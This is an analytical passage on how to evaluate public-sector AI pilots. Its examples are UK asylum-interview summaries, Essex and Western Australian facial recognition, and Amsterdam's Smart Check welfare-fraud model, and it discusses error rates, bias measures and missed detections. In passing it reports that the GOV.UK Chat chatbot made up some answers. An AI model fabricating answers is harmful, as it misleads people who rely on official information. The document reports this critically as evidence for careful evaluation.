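The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, piloted two tools for asylum caseworkers between May and December 2024. One uses a large language model to summarise the transcript of an applicant's interview, which can run to 50 pages or more. The other is a search assistant that finds and summarises the ministry's notes on conditions in applicants' home countries. Caseworkers still make every decision. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) gives the main results.

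| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60 in the first phase, 45 in the second | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey respondents who would keep using it | 65% | 54% |

The comparison groups are a strength of the design. Its main weaknesses are that officials chose offices based on availability and that caseworkers logged their own cases. The summaries cut the time spent reviewing a transcript by 32%. The search tool saved about 12 minutes before the interview and 25 while the caseworker was writing the decision.

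Of the 26 people who answered the first survey, 77% said a summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42% thought it gave the right amount of information. Some complained that the summaries did not show where in the transcript each statement came from. The designers had left that feature out to keep the pilot simple. Only six of the 45 users in the second phase answered the survey, so officials excluded their responses.

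Technical specialists read every summary before a caseworker could use it. They judged 9% inaccurate or incomplete and removed them, and caseworkers handled those cases in the usual way. This is the most useful safety finding in the evaluation because the specialists checked every summary, including those that raised no suspicion. The Home Office did not publish what the mistakes were or how serious they were.

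Removing the faulty summaries was the right way to protect applicants, but it changed what the rest of the pilot measured. To test the tool's effect on decisions, officials had the ministry's quality assurers review a sample of decisions from both groups. The reviewers upheld a similar proportion in each group and traced none of the failures to the tool. But no caseworker had relied on a summary that the specialists had found faulty, so the result applies to the tool combined with a specialist's check of every summary. It is poor evidence about how the tool would perform if the ministry dropped the check to save money.

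The time savings have the same problem, because the 23 minutes covers only the caseworker's time and leaves out the specialist's. If a specialist needed 20 minutes to check each summary against its transcript, the ministry would save three minutes per case. The removals may also have made the comparison unfair. If long, confused interviews are more likely to produce bad summaries, the specialists removed some of the slowest cases from one group and none from the other.

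Leaving the faulty summaries in would probably not have revealed their effect either. Suppose one faulty summary in ten leads to a wrong decision. With 9% of summaries faulty, that is nine wrong decisions per 1,000 cases, or about three among the 334 in the pilot. The quality reviewers checked only a sample of those cases, and the Home Office published neither the sample's size nor the share of decisions upheld. A safer and more informative test would use copies of closed cases, give some caseworkers the faulty summaries and others only the transcripts, and compare their decisions.

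Officials also looked for differences in outcomes between the two groups. They found no significant difference for the most common nationality, but acknowledged that the numbers were too small to test every characteristic. They interviewed 11 users to find out whether staff relied too much on the summaries. None felt influenced, though people may not notice the influence.

The Home Office reported no comparable expert check of the search tool's answers. It relied on users, who said 82% of their queries got sufficient information and references. Among survey respondents, 79% were confident that the answers represented the policy notes accurately. Caseworkers had to open the full note before using it in a decision, which should expose a misleading summary. Opening that note would not show them that the search had missed another relevant one, and a caseworker who already knew about the missing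 note would have had little reason to search.

The search tool is nonetheless the one the ministry has extended to all asylum decision-makers, according to *Automating the hostile environment* by Open Rights Group, a digital-rights organisation. The evaluation had recommended continuous monitoring early in any wider rollout and a full evaluation afterwards.

### Live facial recognition in Essex

In live facial recognition, cameras scan passers-by and software compares each face with a watchlist of people the police are seeking. The software gives each comparison a score and alerts an officer if the score reaches a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alerts but makes the software miss more wanted people. Officers usually discover a false alert when they compare the two pictures or speak to the person, but they don't find out when a wanted person walks past without setting off an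 alert.

Essex Police began using the technology in August 2024, with Corsight software and a threshold of 55. In *Equality impact assessment* (2026), Detective Superintendent Stephen Jennings, who authorises its use, reported 350 alerts, 120 arrests and four false positives from the first 76 deployments. Readers can't tell from these totals how many wanted people the cameras missed. Jennings also described the tests that followed.

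In February 2025, University of Cambridge researchers sent 188 actors past cameras on marked police vans in Chelmsford during a real deployment of live facial recognition. They knew which actors were on the watchlist, so they could count the ones the software missed. At the threshold the force was using, the software recognised 50.7% of the actors on the watchlist, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*.

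The software recognised men more often than women, and Black participants more often than White ones. According to Jennings, it correctly identified about ten more Black people than White people for every 100 of each group who passed the camera, and the difference was statistically significant. The criminologist Matt Bland, one of the researchers, told Wilding and Booth in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that a Black offender passing the cameras was therefore more likely to be identified.

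The test produced only six false positives, but four involved Black participants, who accounted for 536 of the 2,251 observations. Briefly's *UK cops suspend live facial recog as study finds racial bias* reports that the researchers thought chance alone was unlikely to explain the imbalance, but called the result suggestive rather than conclusive. If the six errors were unrelated, chance would produce an imbalance at least this large about 3% of the time. But each participant accounted for about 12 observations on average, so one participant's chance resemblance to someone else could have caused several of the errors. Jennings's summary of the same study lists no disparity in incorrect identifications.

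A second study, the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), found a much higher detection rate. Researchers replayed video from five police deployments in London and Cardiff in 2022. The crowds included 401 volunteers, most of whom had walked past the cameras about ten times. At a threshold of 55, the software recognised 89% of their passes. The rate was 94% for Black men, 92% for Asian men, 89% for Asian women and White women, 88% for Black women and 86% for White men. These differences were not statistically significant.

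That verdict does not rule out a real difference. For men and women combined, the rates were 91% for Black volunteers and 88% for White volunteers, and the published standard errors are compatible with a gap of anywhere from zero to about seven percentage points. Part of the gap may be due to the weather or the location, because more of the Black volunteers took part on the day with the highest detection rate.

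The laboratory also found no significant difference between groups in false alerts at a threshold of 55, but there were only seven false alerts, all caused by three people. At a threshold of 50 there were 21, none involving White volunteers, and the differences between groups were significant.

The company had given Essex even better figures when the force was choosing its software. In a 2022 trial organised by the US Department of Homeland Security, Corsight's algorithm recognised 99.8% of participants overall and more than 99.3% in every skin-tone group.

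| Test | Conditions | People correctly recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Homeland Security | Organised trial of algorithms with several camera systems | 99.8% |
| National Physical Laboratory | Replayed street video and photographs taken the same day | 89% |
| University of Cambridge | Live police deployment in Chelmsford | 50.7% |

The software versions may have differed, so the table can't show how much the setting alone mattered. But an official who read only the American result would have expected the cameras to miss almost nobody. The other laboratory evidence, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, would not have changed that expectation because it measured false matches rather than misses. The false match rate ranged from 1 in 2,000 for White women to about 1 in 909 for Black women.

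Nobody has publicly explained why the two British studies differ so much. The laboratory's study used same-day photographs, which probably helped the software, since police watchlists can contain old or poor-quality pictures. The county's data ethics committee advised the force not to ignore either study and to bring the two research teams together to look for an explanation, according to ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025).

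If each of the 350 alerts correctly matched one passing person, an 89% detection rate would mean that the cameras missed about 40 wanted or missing people. A 50.7% rate would mean that they missed about 340.

Both studies came after live use had begun. Officers had run a two-day acceptance test in July 2024, so the campaign group Big Brother Watch went too far when it accused the force of deploying a system it had not tested. Jennings reports that the test produced no false positives at a threshold of 45, but he gives no detection rate.

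Essex Police stopped its deployments on August 26, 2025. Jennings attributes the pause to three false positives in the preceding nine days and to the Cambridge findings. The public learned of the pause in March 2026 through an audit by the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator. By then the force had tightened its rules on image quality and planned to resume deployments, and the supplier had said it had reduced the disparity.

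It did so in April, keeping the threshold at 55. The software has since scanned 353,000 faces without a false match, according to a company announcement reported in Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. That figure doesn't measure misses. Essex Police's published deployment logs don't record them either, and the force's website lists no planted test later than the two studies. The detection rate of the updated software is therefore unknown.

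### Methods that reveal misses

Planting known cases, as the Cambridge researchers did, is the most direct method because the evaluator knows the right answer in advance. A benefits office could submit invented claims with deliberate errors. But planted cases may be easier than real ones. The National Physical Laboratory's volunteers were told not to look down at their phones as they approached the camera, while someone avoiding the police might pull down a hat. Similarly, staff who invent fraudulent claims will mostly use types of fraud they already know about.

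Planted tests can also miss unusual false positives. In the laboratory's study, no false alert scored above 61, but on August 26, 2025, the Essex system wrongly matched a passer-by to a missing child with a score of 75. The child's photograph was a side view, whereas the laboratory's volunteers had faced the camera for theirs.

An agency that can't plant people may be able to rerun its recordings at a more sensitive setting. Essex Police did this after a false positive in October 2024. The live system had produced five alerts that day, one of them false. At a lower threshold of 40, the same footage produced four more, all for people who appeared to be on the watchlist, although officers could not be certain. That suggests the live system had recognised four people on the watchlist and missed four others, close to the rate the Cambridge researchers later measured. The method is cheap and uses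 real passers-by, but it can't find anyone the software still misses at the lower threshold.

The best remedy for selective labels in benefit claims is to investigate a random sample of the unflagged claims. Even a modest sample can distinguish a very bad system from a fairly good one. In the invented office, checking 100 of the 879 unflagged claims would turn up about 11 errors if the system had missed 96, and probably one or none if it had missed six.

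A random check of 100 claims can't establish that the system is good. Even if all 100 were correct, there could plausibly be up to 24 errors among the 879 claims, by the 95% convention used for the rule of three. Since the system found 24 incorrect claims, it might have missed half of the total. Random checks also subject people to investigation without suspicion, so an agency should keep paying them while it investigates. In some settings such checks would be hard to justify, as when police stop random shoppers to see whether they are on a watchlist.

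Where the ground truth is a matter of judgement, two reviewers can assess the same outputs without seeing each other's answers. The overlap between their findings gives an estimate of what both missed. If the first reviewer finds *a* errors, the second finds *b*, and *c* of these are the same, then:

estimated total errors = *ab*/*c*

Suppose two specialists read the same 400 summaries, and each finds 36 faulty ones, or 9%. If 27 of these are the same, they have found 45 faulty summaries between them. The second specialist found 27 of the first one's 36, or three-quarters, and so probably found three-quarters of all the faulty summaries. The formula therefore gives a total of 36 × 36 / 27 = 48, so there are probably about three that neither specialist found, and the true error rate is about 12%.

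The formula is reliable only if an error one reviewer misses is no harder than average for the other to find. Both may overlook a subtle omission, and the estimate will then be too low. Two reviewers can also misunderstand the rules in the same way, and neither can spot a problem that isn't recorded in the file.

Appeals bring in information from outside the file, because the person affected has a reason to find the mistake and may have evidence that the agency never saw. But they miss many errors. If an agency wrongly refuses 100 people, 40 of them appeal and 30 win, the appeal record will show 30 errors. It will also leave out decisions wrongly made in someone's favour, because nobody appeals against those. People without a lawyer, good English or much time may be less likely to appeal, so the record can also be misleading about who is harmed most. An appeal may also succeed because of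 new evidence, so a successful appeal doesn't always prove that the original output was wrong.

The Home Office does not tell asylum applicants when caseworkers use the tools, according to SOAS's *The use of AI in the UK asylum system*, so applicants can't point out errors in a summary they don't know exists. The Home Office could partly compensate by keeping each summary with the case file and recording which decisions involved one. It could then compare how often tribunals overturn refusals made with and without the tool, starting with the 334 and 95 cases from its own pilot.

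## Testing whether errors fall on some groups more than others

Once evaluators know which outputs were wrong, they can check whether the mistakes affected some groups more than others. A fraud model that wrongly flags 5% of honest claimants might flag 3% of those who are citizens and 12% of those who are immigrants, and the overall rate would not show the difference.

Outsiders can rarely test whether a government system's errors fall on some groups more than others. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), a fairness audit of a public employment agency, notes that comparatively few independent evaluations cover the systems governments use in employment and welfare. The best documented welfare pilot is Amsterdam's Smart Check. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city gave an investigative newsroom the code and several versions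 of the model, and ran the reporters' tests on city data.

### How Smart Check worked

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators, who may demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home. Payments can be delayed during the investigation. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to city figures in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to do the first check in place of caseworkers. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and to find errors in a larger share of the applications it investigated.

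The model scored each application on 15 features, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. Any application that scored above 0.56 went to the investigators. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid features that can stand in for them, such as postcodes. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets staff see how each feature affected a score.

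The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations. The city admitted that the labels were open to subjective interpretation. If staff had judged immigrants more harshly, the model could have learned the same bias. The files also differed from ordinary applications, because staff had labelled more than half of them as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in the ordinary process.

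The city first ran a shadow test on applications submitted between April 26, 2021 and March 28, 2022. Experts re-examined those the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

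The city then measured its caseworkers' errors in the same way, which agencies rarely do. The caseworkers' errors fell more often on women and Dutch nationals. Without this comparison, officials would have known that the model's errors were uneven, but not that switching from caseworkers to the model would make matters worse for immigrants.

### Four measures of one model

The city compared groups by false positive share, the number of people wrongly flagged divided by the total number of people in the group. It reasoned that needless investigations harm the people investigated, so this share should be the same for every group. It rejected the false discovery rate, the share of flags that are wrong, because it thought that rate measured the model's efficiency rather than its effect on vulnerable people.

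False positive share is also easier to calculate. An agency already knows the size of each group, so it only has to check the flagged applications. The false positive rate requires checking unflagged applications as well, which most pilots don't do.

Lighthouse Reports published figures for the original model's treatment of Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Group that looks worse off |
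|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% | Non-Dutch |
| False discovery rate | 39.6% | 33.3% | Dutch |

A critic could point out that honest non-Dutch applicants were far more likely to face an investigation, as the third row shows. A defender could reply that flags on non-Dutch applicants were also more likely to be justified, as the fourth row shows.

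Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives the share of applications that were not worth investigating, which is 53% for Dutch applicants and 40% for the others. The base rates, or the shares that were worth investigating, were therefore 47% and 60%. Lighthouse Reports does not say which data set these figures describe. The gap in false positive share matches the one in the shadow test, but base rates this high look more like those in the training files.

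When base rates differ between groups, an imperfect model cannot satisfy every measure of fairness. Suppose the model had wrongly flagged 30% of honest applicants in both groups and correctly flagged 50% of the applications worth investigating. Out of 1,000 Dutch applicants, it would have made 159 wrong flags and 235 correct ones. Out of 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, it would have made 120 wrong flags and 300 correct ones. The false discovery rate, the city's chosen measure, would be 40% for Dutch applicants and 29% for the others, so the model would count as biased against Dutch people even though its error rates were identical for both groups.

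The general rule comes from rearranging the earlier formula for the false discovery rate (*FDR*), in which *b* is the base rate, *d* the share of incorrect applications found and *f* the false positive rate:

*f*/*d* = [*b*/(1 − *b*)] × [*FDR*/(1 − *FDR*)]

If two groups have the same false discovery rate but different base rates, the right-hand side differs between them, so *f* and *d* can't both be the same across the groups. The only exception is a model that never flags anyone wrongly.

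No adjustment can close every gap, but several can shrink together. If the original model had flagged fewer non-Dutch applicants, the gaps in the first three rows of the table could all have narrowed, though the gap in the fourth would probably have widened. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes too far in concluding that reducing the gap on one measure always increases it on another.

Honest non-Dutch applicants would have been at a disadvantage even if the model had succeeded on the city's measure. If the people it wrongly flagged had made up 14% of each group, it would have flagged 26% of honest Dutch applicants and 35% of honest non-Dutch applicants, because honest applicants made up a smaller share of the non-Dutch group. Applicants who had filled in the form correctly would have good reason to care more about those two figures than about the equal 14%.

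The last three measures also depend on the verdicts of the staff who check the flags. Suppose staff were wrong about one in ten of the flags they recorded as correct for non-Dutch applicants. The false discovery rate for non-Dutch applicants would then rise from 33% to 40%, about the same as for Dutch applicants. When staff judge a group too harshly, they record some of its false positives as correct flags, so a bias test based on their verdicts will understate the harm to that group.

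### Reweighting the training data

The team expected the city to cancel the project if the bias remained. It turned to reweighting, a technique that makes some training examples count for more than others. The standard method, described in *fairmodels* (2021), a paper on software for detecting bias, gives each combination of group and outcome its own weight:

weight = share expected if group and outcome were unrelated / share observed

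The expected share is the group's share of the data multiplied by the outcome's share. In an invented set of 1,000 past investigations, 400 concern people with a non-Western nationality, and half of all cases turned out to be worth investigating.

| Nationality and outcome | Observed | Expected if unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 240 | 200 | 0.83 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 160 | 200 | 1.25 |
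| Western, worth investigating | 260 | 300 | 1.15 |
| Western, not worth investigating | 340 | 300 | 0.88 |

After reweighting, half of each group counts as worth investigating, so features that only hint at nationality are less useful to the model. Amsterdam shifted its weights in the same directions.

The standard method aims to flag each group at the same rate. Amsterdam's measure was the false positive share, so the city had to check whether those shares had become equal as well. They had become almost exactly equal for Western and non-Western nationalities. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in the false discovery rate had grown substantially, and the team had not tried to correct differences unrelated to nationality.

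### The live pilot

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the reweighted model, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model was supposed to reduce the number of investigations but increased it, and was barely better than caseworkers at identifying applications that deserved investigation. It wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than non-Dutch applicants.

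The city gives a more favourable account in its project summary on openresearch.amsterdam. It reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but it calls the bias analysis inconclusive.

The accounts also differ on what the caseworkers did. According to the Pulitzer Center article, a human reviewed the same applications at the same time as the model, which would have allowed a direct comparison. Lighthouse Reports, which took part in the same investigation, writes that the model fully replaced the old screening and that the city could therefore no longer compare the two. The city's description in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* fits Lighthouse's account. An enforcement employee checked each flagged application before a full investigation began. Benefits staff processed the others and could still refer them to the investigators.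 People therefore handled every application, but the procedure included no separate screening by staff who didn't know the model's answer.

Without that separate screening, anyone comparing the model with caseworkers has to use the caseworkers' earlier results, and the applicants may have changed since then. The city and the reporters might disagree because they chose different earlier results, but neither account addresses the contradiction.

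The sources differ even on the dates. The city's Algorithm Register gives April to July 2023, the city's summary gives April to August, and Lighthouse Reports gives June to August.

Lighthouse Reports suspects that flags increased because the threshold was too low for ordinary applicants. A rough calculation supports this. About half the cases in the training files were worth investigating. If the scores were accurate probabilities for those files, a score of 0.56 meant a 56% chance that a case was worth investigating. In a group of applicants where only 7% were worth investigating, the same score would mean a chance of about 9%. The city could have raised the threshold, but that would have changed which people the model flagged, so the city would have had to restart the bias test.

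### Whether chance could explain the new bias

Two different versions of the model produced the results that press accounts describe as a reversal, from bias against men and immigrants to bias against women and Dutch nationals. Reweighting had removed most of the nationality gap in the earlier data before the pilot began, so the pilot showed a balanced model becoming unbalanced. Some of that is to be expected. If the team adjusted the weights until the results looked even on one set of applications, the weights would partly have fit chance patterns in that set, and new applications would have different ones.

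Whether the gap between women and men could be due to chance depends on how many people the model wrongly flagged. The table uses a hypothetical 800 applicants of each sex and keeps the gap at the reported 22%.

| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | Women wrongly flagged | Men wrongly flagged | Probability of a gap this large by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 44 | 36 | 36% |
| 10% | 88 | 72 | 18% |
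| 20% | 176 | 144 | 5% |

The gap would be statistically significant at the usual level only if the model had wrongly flagged about a fifth of all applicants. A threshold that was too low could have produced that share, but it is nearly three times the share that caseworkers used to flag, rightly or wrongly. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of applicants, the data would be compatible with women being wrongly flagged anywhere from 9% less often to 64% more often than men.

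Lighthouse Reports compared results for eight characteristics, and each extra comparison makes it more likely that at least one will look significant by chance. If the eight comparisons were unrelated and there were no real bias, that probability would be about one in three. The actual figure is lower because the characteristics overlap. For example, three of them are age below 30, below 40 and below 50.

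The city's word "inconclusive" is therefore easier to defend than the claim that bias had returned. But it shouldn't reassure applicants, because a real gap of 22% between women and men could have produced the same data. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing, which would have added roughly 5,000 applications at the pilot's pace. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of applicants, the chance of detecting a gap that size with those extra applications would be a little under two in three, according to the power formula. By comparison, the audit in *Applied and Filtered* covers five years of real decisions, so its researchers can see whether a disparity persists.

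### Parents and overlapping groups

The city never tested whether the model treated parents differently. Lighthouse Reports did, and found that the original model had a higher false positive rate for full-time parents than for people without children. Reweighting by nationality widened that gap. In the live pilot, applicants with children were also more likely to be wrongly flagged, though chance may have contributed.

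Amsterdam could have discovered the problem before it used the model on real applicants. Its officials calculated the results for parents when the reporters asked, so the city had the necessary data. It also had a reason to check, because it had once used a system called the Fraud Scorecard, which treated parenthood as a risk factor.

A model can also be biased against people in a particular combination of groups. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city, warned officials before the pilot that reweighting might reduce bias against immigrants as a whole and still leave the model unfair to immigrant women. Comparing men with women, and immigrants with Dutch people, can miss such bias. For example, a hypothetical model might wrongly flag 5 of 100 Dutch men, 15 of 100 Dutch women, 15 of 100 immigrant men and 5 of 100 immigrant women. Its false positive share would be 10%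 for men, women, Dutch people and immigrants alike, although Dutch women and immigrant men would be three times as likely as the others to be wrongly flagged.

No pilot can test every combination of characteristics. Eight yes-or-no characteristics produce 256 combinations, so a pilot of 1,600 people would have an average of about six people in each. An agency has to decide beforehand which few combinations matter most and recruit enough people to test them. De Zwart concluded that the city should not use such a model at all. But the same hidden patterns can exist in caseworkers' decisions, and Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, thought many of de Zwart's concerns applied to those decisions too.

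### The decision to stop

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, announced in November 2023 that he was stopping the pilot, and the city council agreed the following April. According to openresearch.amsterdam, he stopped it because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the final shelving later, to the fall of 2024.

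No pilot could have met that condition. A large enough sample can show that a gap is probably smaller than, say, two percentage points, but it can't show that there is no gap. The city's audit office had advised the executive to discuss with the council how much certainty about bias the city should seek and could achieve. In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), dated October 10, the executive accepted the advice and planned the discussion for the first half of 2024. By then the live pilot was over, and the city had to interpret its results without an agreed standard.

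The city still deserves credit for giving up the model after about 1,600 applications, even though it had spent an estimated €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte. The Dutch national government, by contrast, wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents over six years when it used an algorithm to look for childcare benefits fraud.

But in March 2022, before the pilot began, the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, recommended that the city abandon it. The council argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that processing everyone's personal data to find them was disproportionate. It also objected to treating age as a sign of risk. The developers removed age and some other variables, then carried on. The elected city council heard about the pilot only in the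 month it was due to start.

No bias test could have addressed most of the Participation Council's objection. A model with equal error rates for every group would still have scored every applicant to find a small minority of them. The pilot could have answered part of the objection by showing a large gain in accuracy, which would have spared many honest applicants an investigation and made the intrusion easier to justify. The disputed results did not show such a gain. De Zwart advised the city in November 2023 to end the project, arguing that it had not demonstrated enough benefit to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment.

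After stopping the pilot, Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, whose mistakes had fallen more heavily on the same groups that fared worse in the pilot. The city promised a report on bias in the human process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

### Rotterdam and France

Other agencies have used comparable models without testing them for bias. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare-fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. CNAF, the French social security agency, confirmed it had never audited its model for bias. Campaigners have since challenged the French system in court, claiming it discriminates against people with disabilities and low incomes.

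Rotterdam's system was officially a pilot too. In 2021, members of the Dutch lower house asked the government about the project, which still had pilot status after four years although it was selecting more and more people for checks (Tweede Kamer, 2021). The government's answer cited Rotterdam's audit office, which had found that the city paid attention to ethical principles when using algorithms, but not yet everywhere. Paying attention to principles does not necessarily include counting how many women and men a model wrongly flags.

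Reporters eventually tested the model themselves, after spending two years pursuing its code, training data and model file, according to Lighthouse Reports' *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it*. They found bias against women, parents and people whose first language was not Dutch, and Rotterdam has suspended the system. The city had no test of its own comparing groups, so it could have extended the pilot for another four years without discovering the bias.

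Dutch officials now have plenty of advice on how to look for bias. *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026), from the technical university in Eindhoven, mentions a non-discrimination handbook commissioned by the interior ministry in 2021, Amsterdam's *Fairness Handbook* of 2022 and a national framework that has collected practical guidance since 2024. Amsterdam had its handbook before the live pilot but still did not test the results for parents.

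Outsiders can help find such gaps without seeing anyone's file. In Amsterdam, data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the reporters wrote the tests, city officials ran them on the real data, and the reporters received only totals for each group. The arrangement was slow and required trust, since the city could in principle have sent false numbers. The city also could not reproduce some of its own earlier results, including how it had split the data for training and testing. Still, the totals showed the higher error rate for parents, which the city's own bias analysis had missed.

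## What pilots count as success

Amsterdam stopped its Smart Check pilot after comparing the model's mistakes across groups of applicants. If the city had measured only the hours its caseworkers saved, it might have found no reason to stop.

Agencies use six main kinds of measure to judge a pilot, and each can reveal some failures but not others.

| Measure | Failures it can reveal | Failures it misses |
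|---|---|---|
| Time saved | A tool that slows staff down | Mistakes that somebody else has to correct or suffer later |
| User satisfaction | A tool that is awkward or makes obvious errors | Convincing errors, and anything that happens to people outside the office |
| Money recovered | A system that costs more than it brings in | Honest people put under investigation, and debts wrongly demanded and paid |
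| Arrests | A system that finds nobody | Wrongful stops, wanted people who walk past, and arrests that police would have made anyway |
| Accuracy | Wrong outputs among those that somebody checks | Wrong outputs that nobody checks, and how much damage each one does |
| Harm to the people affected | Lost payments, needless stops, refused care | Harm that nobody reports, or that appears after the pilot ends |

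Harm is the most expensive of these to measure because somebody has to follow the cases of the people affected. An agency can usually get the other figures from a staff survey, a ledger or an arrest log.

Money recovered is a risky measure of success because mistakes can increase it. The invented benefits office described earlier flagged 24 incorrect claims and 97 correct ones. If it recovers £500 on each incorrect claim, it will report £12,000. If staff also mistake ten of the correct claims for incorrect ones, and those ten claimants each pay £500 because they don't know how to appeal, the office will report £17,000 and the pilot will look over 40% more successful. The savings in the Medicare pilot are ambiguous for the same reason.

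User satisfaction depends on which errors users notice. In late 2023 the UK's Government Digital Service tested GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot that answers questions using the government's website. Nearly 70% of users found the answers useful, but the team concluded that the answers were not accurate enough for an official site and found that the chatbot had made a few of them up. People usually ask the government a question because they don't know the answer, so it is hard for them to notice a wrong one. The team added restrictions on what the chatbot would answer before a larger trial with business users in late 2024.

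Even accuracy, the measure that seems closest to safety, can vary widely depending on what an agency chooses to divide the errors by.

### Two error rates in Western Australia

Western Australia's police ran the country's first live facial recognition trial from June 22 to October 31, 2026. Officers parked a marked van with cameras in busy public places. Their watchlist held about 4,000 people at the start, according to Biometric Update's *Western Australia’s LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation*.

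The Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* gives the results of 100 deployments at 43 locations. The system scanned 1,380,882 faces and produced 292 alerts, nine of them incorrect. Police made 122 arrests, spoke to 146 registered sex offenders and identified ten people whose welfare concerned them. The force divided the nine incorrect alerts by the number of faces scanned and reported an error rate of 0.00065%, which it said reflected "a high level of system accuracy". As a share of alerts, the error rate was 3.08%.

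| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How often does a scan of a passer-by set off a false alert? | 9 / 1,380,882 | 0.00065% |
| When the system gives an alert, how often is it wrong? | 9 / 292 | 3.08% |
| How often does someone on the list walk past unnoticed? | Missed people / all listed people who passed | Unknown |

The system wrongly picked out about one face in 153,000. That is almost exactly the false positive rate, because nearly everyone who walks past the van should not set off an alert. About one alert in 32 was wrong, which is the false discovery rate. A shopper can take some comfort from the false positive rate, but an officer who is about to approach somebody needs to know the false discovery rate.

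The force could have reported an error rate of just 0.02% per face even if all 292 alerts had been wrong.

The rate per alert is more informative but less certain, because it is based on only nine errors. The 95% confidence interval, the range of underlying rates reasonably compatible with the result, runs from about 1.6% to 5.8%, or roughly one alert in 60 to one in 17 (by Wilson's method, which suits small counts). If one person caused several of the nine errors, the range would be wider.

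Error rates based on small counts are unstable. Biometric Update reported that two of 33 alerts in the first week were incorrect, or 6%. Over the rest of the trial, seven of 259 were incorrect, or 2.7%. The force may have improved its procedures after the first week, but chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

The rate per face also depends on where the van parks. At the Perth Royal Show, an annual fair, the system scanned 223,749 faces and gave 15 alerts, or about one for every 15,000 faces, compared with one for every 4,200 elsewhere. If two of the 15 alerts at the show had been wrong, the error rate would have been 13% per alert but 0.0009% per face. A force could therefore lower its published error rate by scanning larger crowds with fewer wanted people in them.

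Some critics predicted far more false alerts than the trial produced. Cohen Snelling, writing for the digital-rights group Electronic Frontiers Australia, repeated the group's warning that a false positive rate of 0.1% would cause about 100 false alerts in a crowd of 100,000. The force reported a rate about 150 times lower, which would produce fewer than one false alert on average in a crowd of that size.

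### What followed the alerts

The results do not describe what happened to the nine people the system wrongly matched. Under the trial's procedures, an officer reviewed each alert before deciding whether to speak to the person, so some of the nine may never have known about the match, and others may have had to prove who they were in front of a crowd. To measure harm, the force would have to record how long officers held each person, whether they searched or restrained them, and whether the same person had set off a false alert before.

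The published totals also do not show how many alerts led to an arrest. In the first week, the force counted 19 arrests, 21 registered sex offenders and two welfare checks, which makes 42 outcomes but only 33 alerts. Either some people appear in two categories or some arrests did not begin with an alert. The totals of 122 arrests and 292 alerts therefore don't establish that 42% of alerts led to an arrest.

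British police publish more detail in some cases. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) lists the watchlist size, the faces seen and the outcomes for each deployment, and separates confirmed alerts from unconfirmed ones. On December 12, 2025, the force's system gave 15 alerts in Manchester city centre. Officers confirmed 13 as correct, and the register lists the other two as true but unconfirmed. This distinction matters when errors are few. If ten of the alerts that the Western Australian force counted as correct were unconfirmed and wrong, its error rate per alert would double to 6.5%.

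An arrest count can also overstate what the cameras add, because police arrest wanted people without them too. During a press conference in the first week, the system picked out a woman wanted for failing to appear in court, and officers approached her. The trial deserves credit for finding her that day, but if police would have found her at home a week later, the technology saved only a week, and the same hours of police work might have produced other arrests. The force could have estimated the difference by leaving some people with similar warrants off the alert list and tracking when police found them, at least for minor offences where a delay was acceptable.

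The 146 conversations with registered sex offenders outnumber the arrests but are harder to interpret, because each conversation may or may not have revealed a breach of the offender's conditions. The total measures police activity, and the public would need to know how many conversations revealed a breach to judge what that activity achieved.

### Missed matches and Aboriginal people

The force's headline results don't include the number of missed matches. Researchers measured two detection rates for the Essex software, 89% and 50.7%. At those rates, the 283 correct alerts would imply about 35 and 275 missed people, respectively. Neither number is an estimate for Western Australia, because the state's trial appears to have used software from a different company, NEC.

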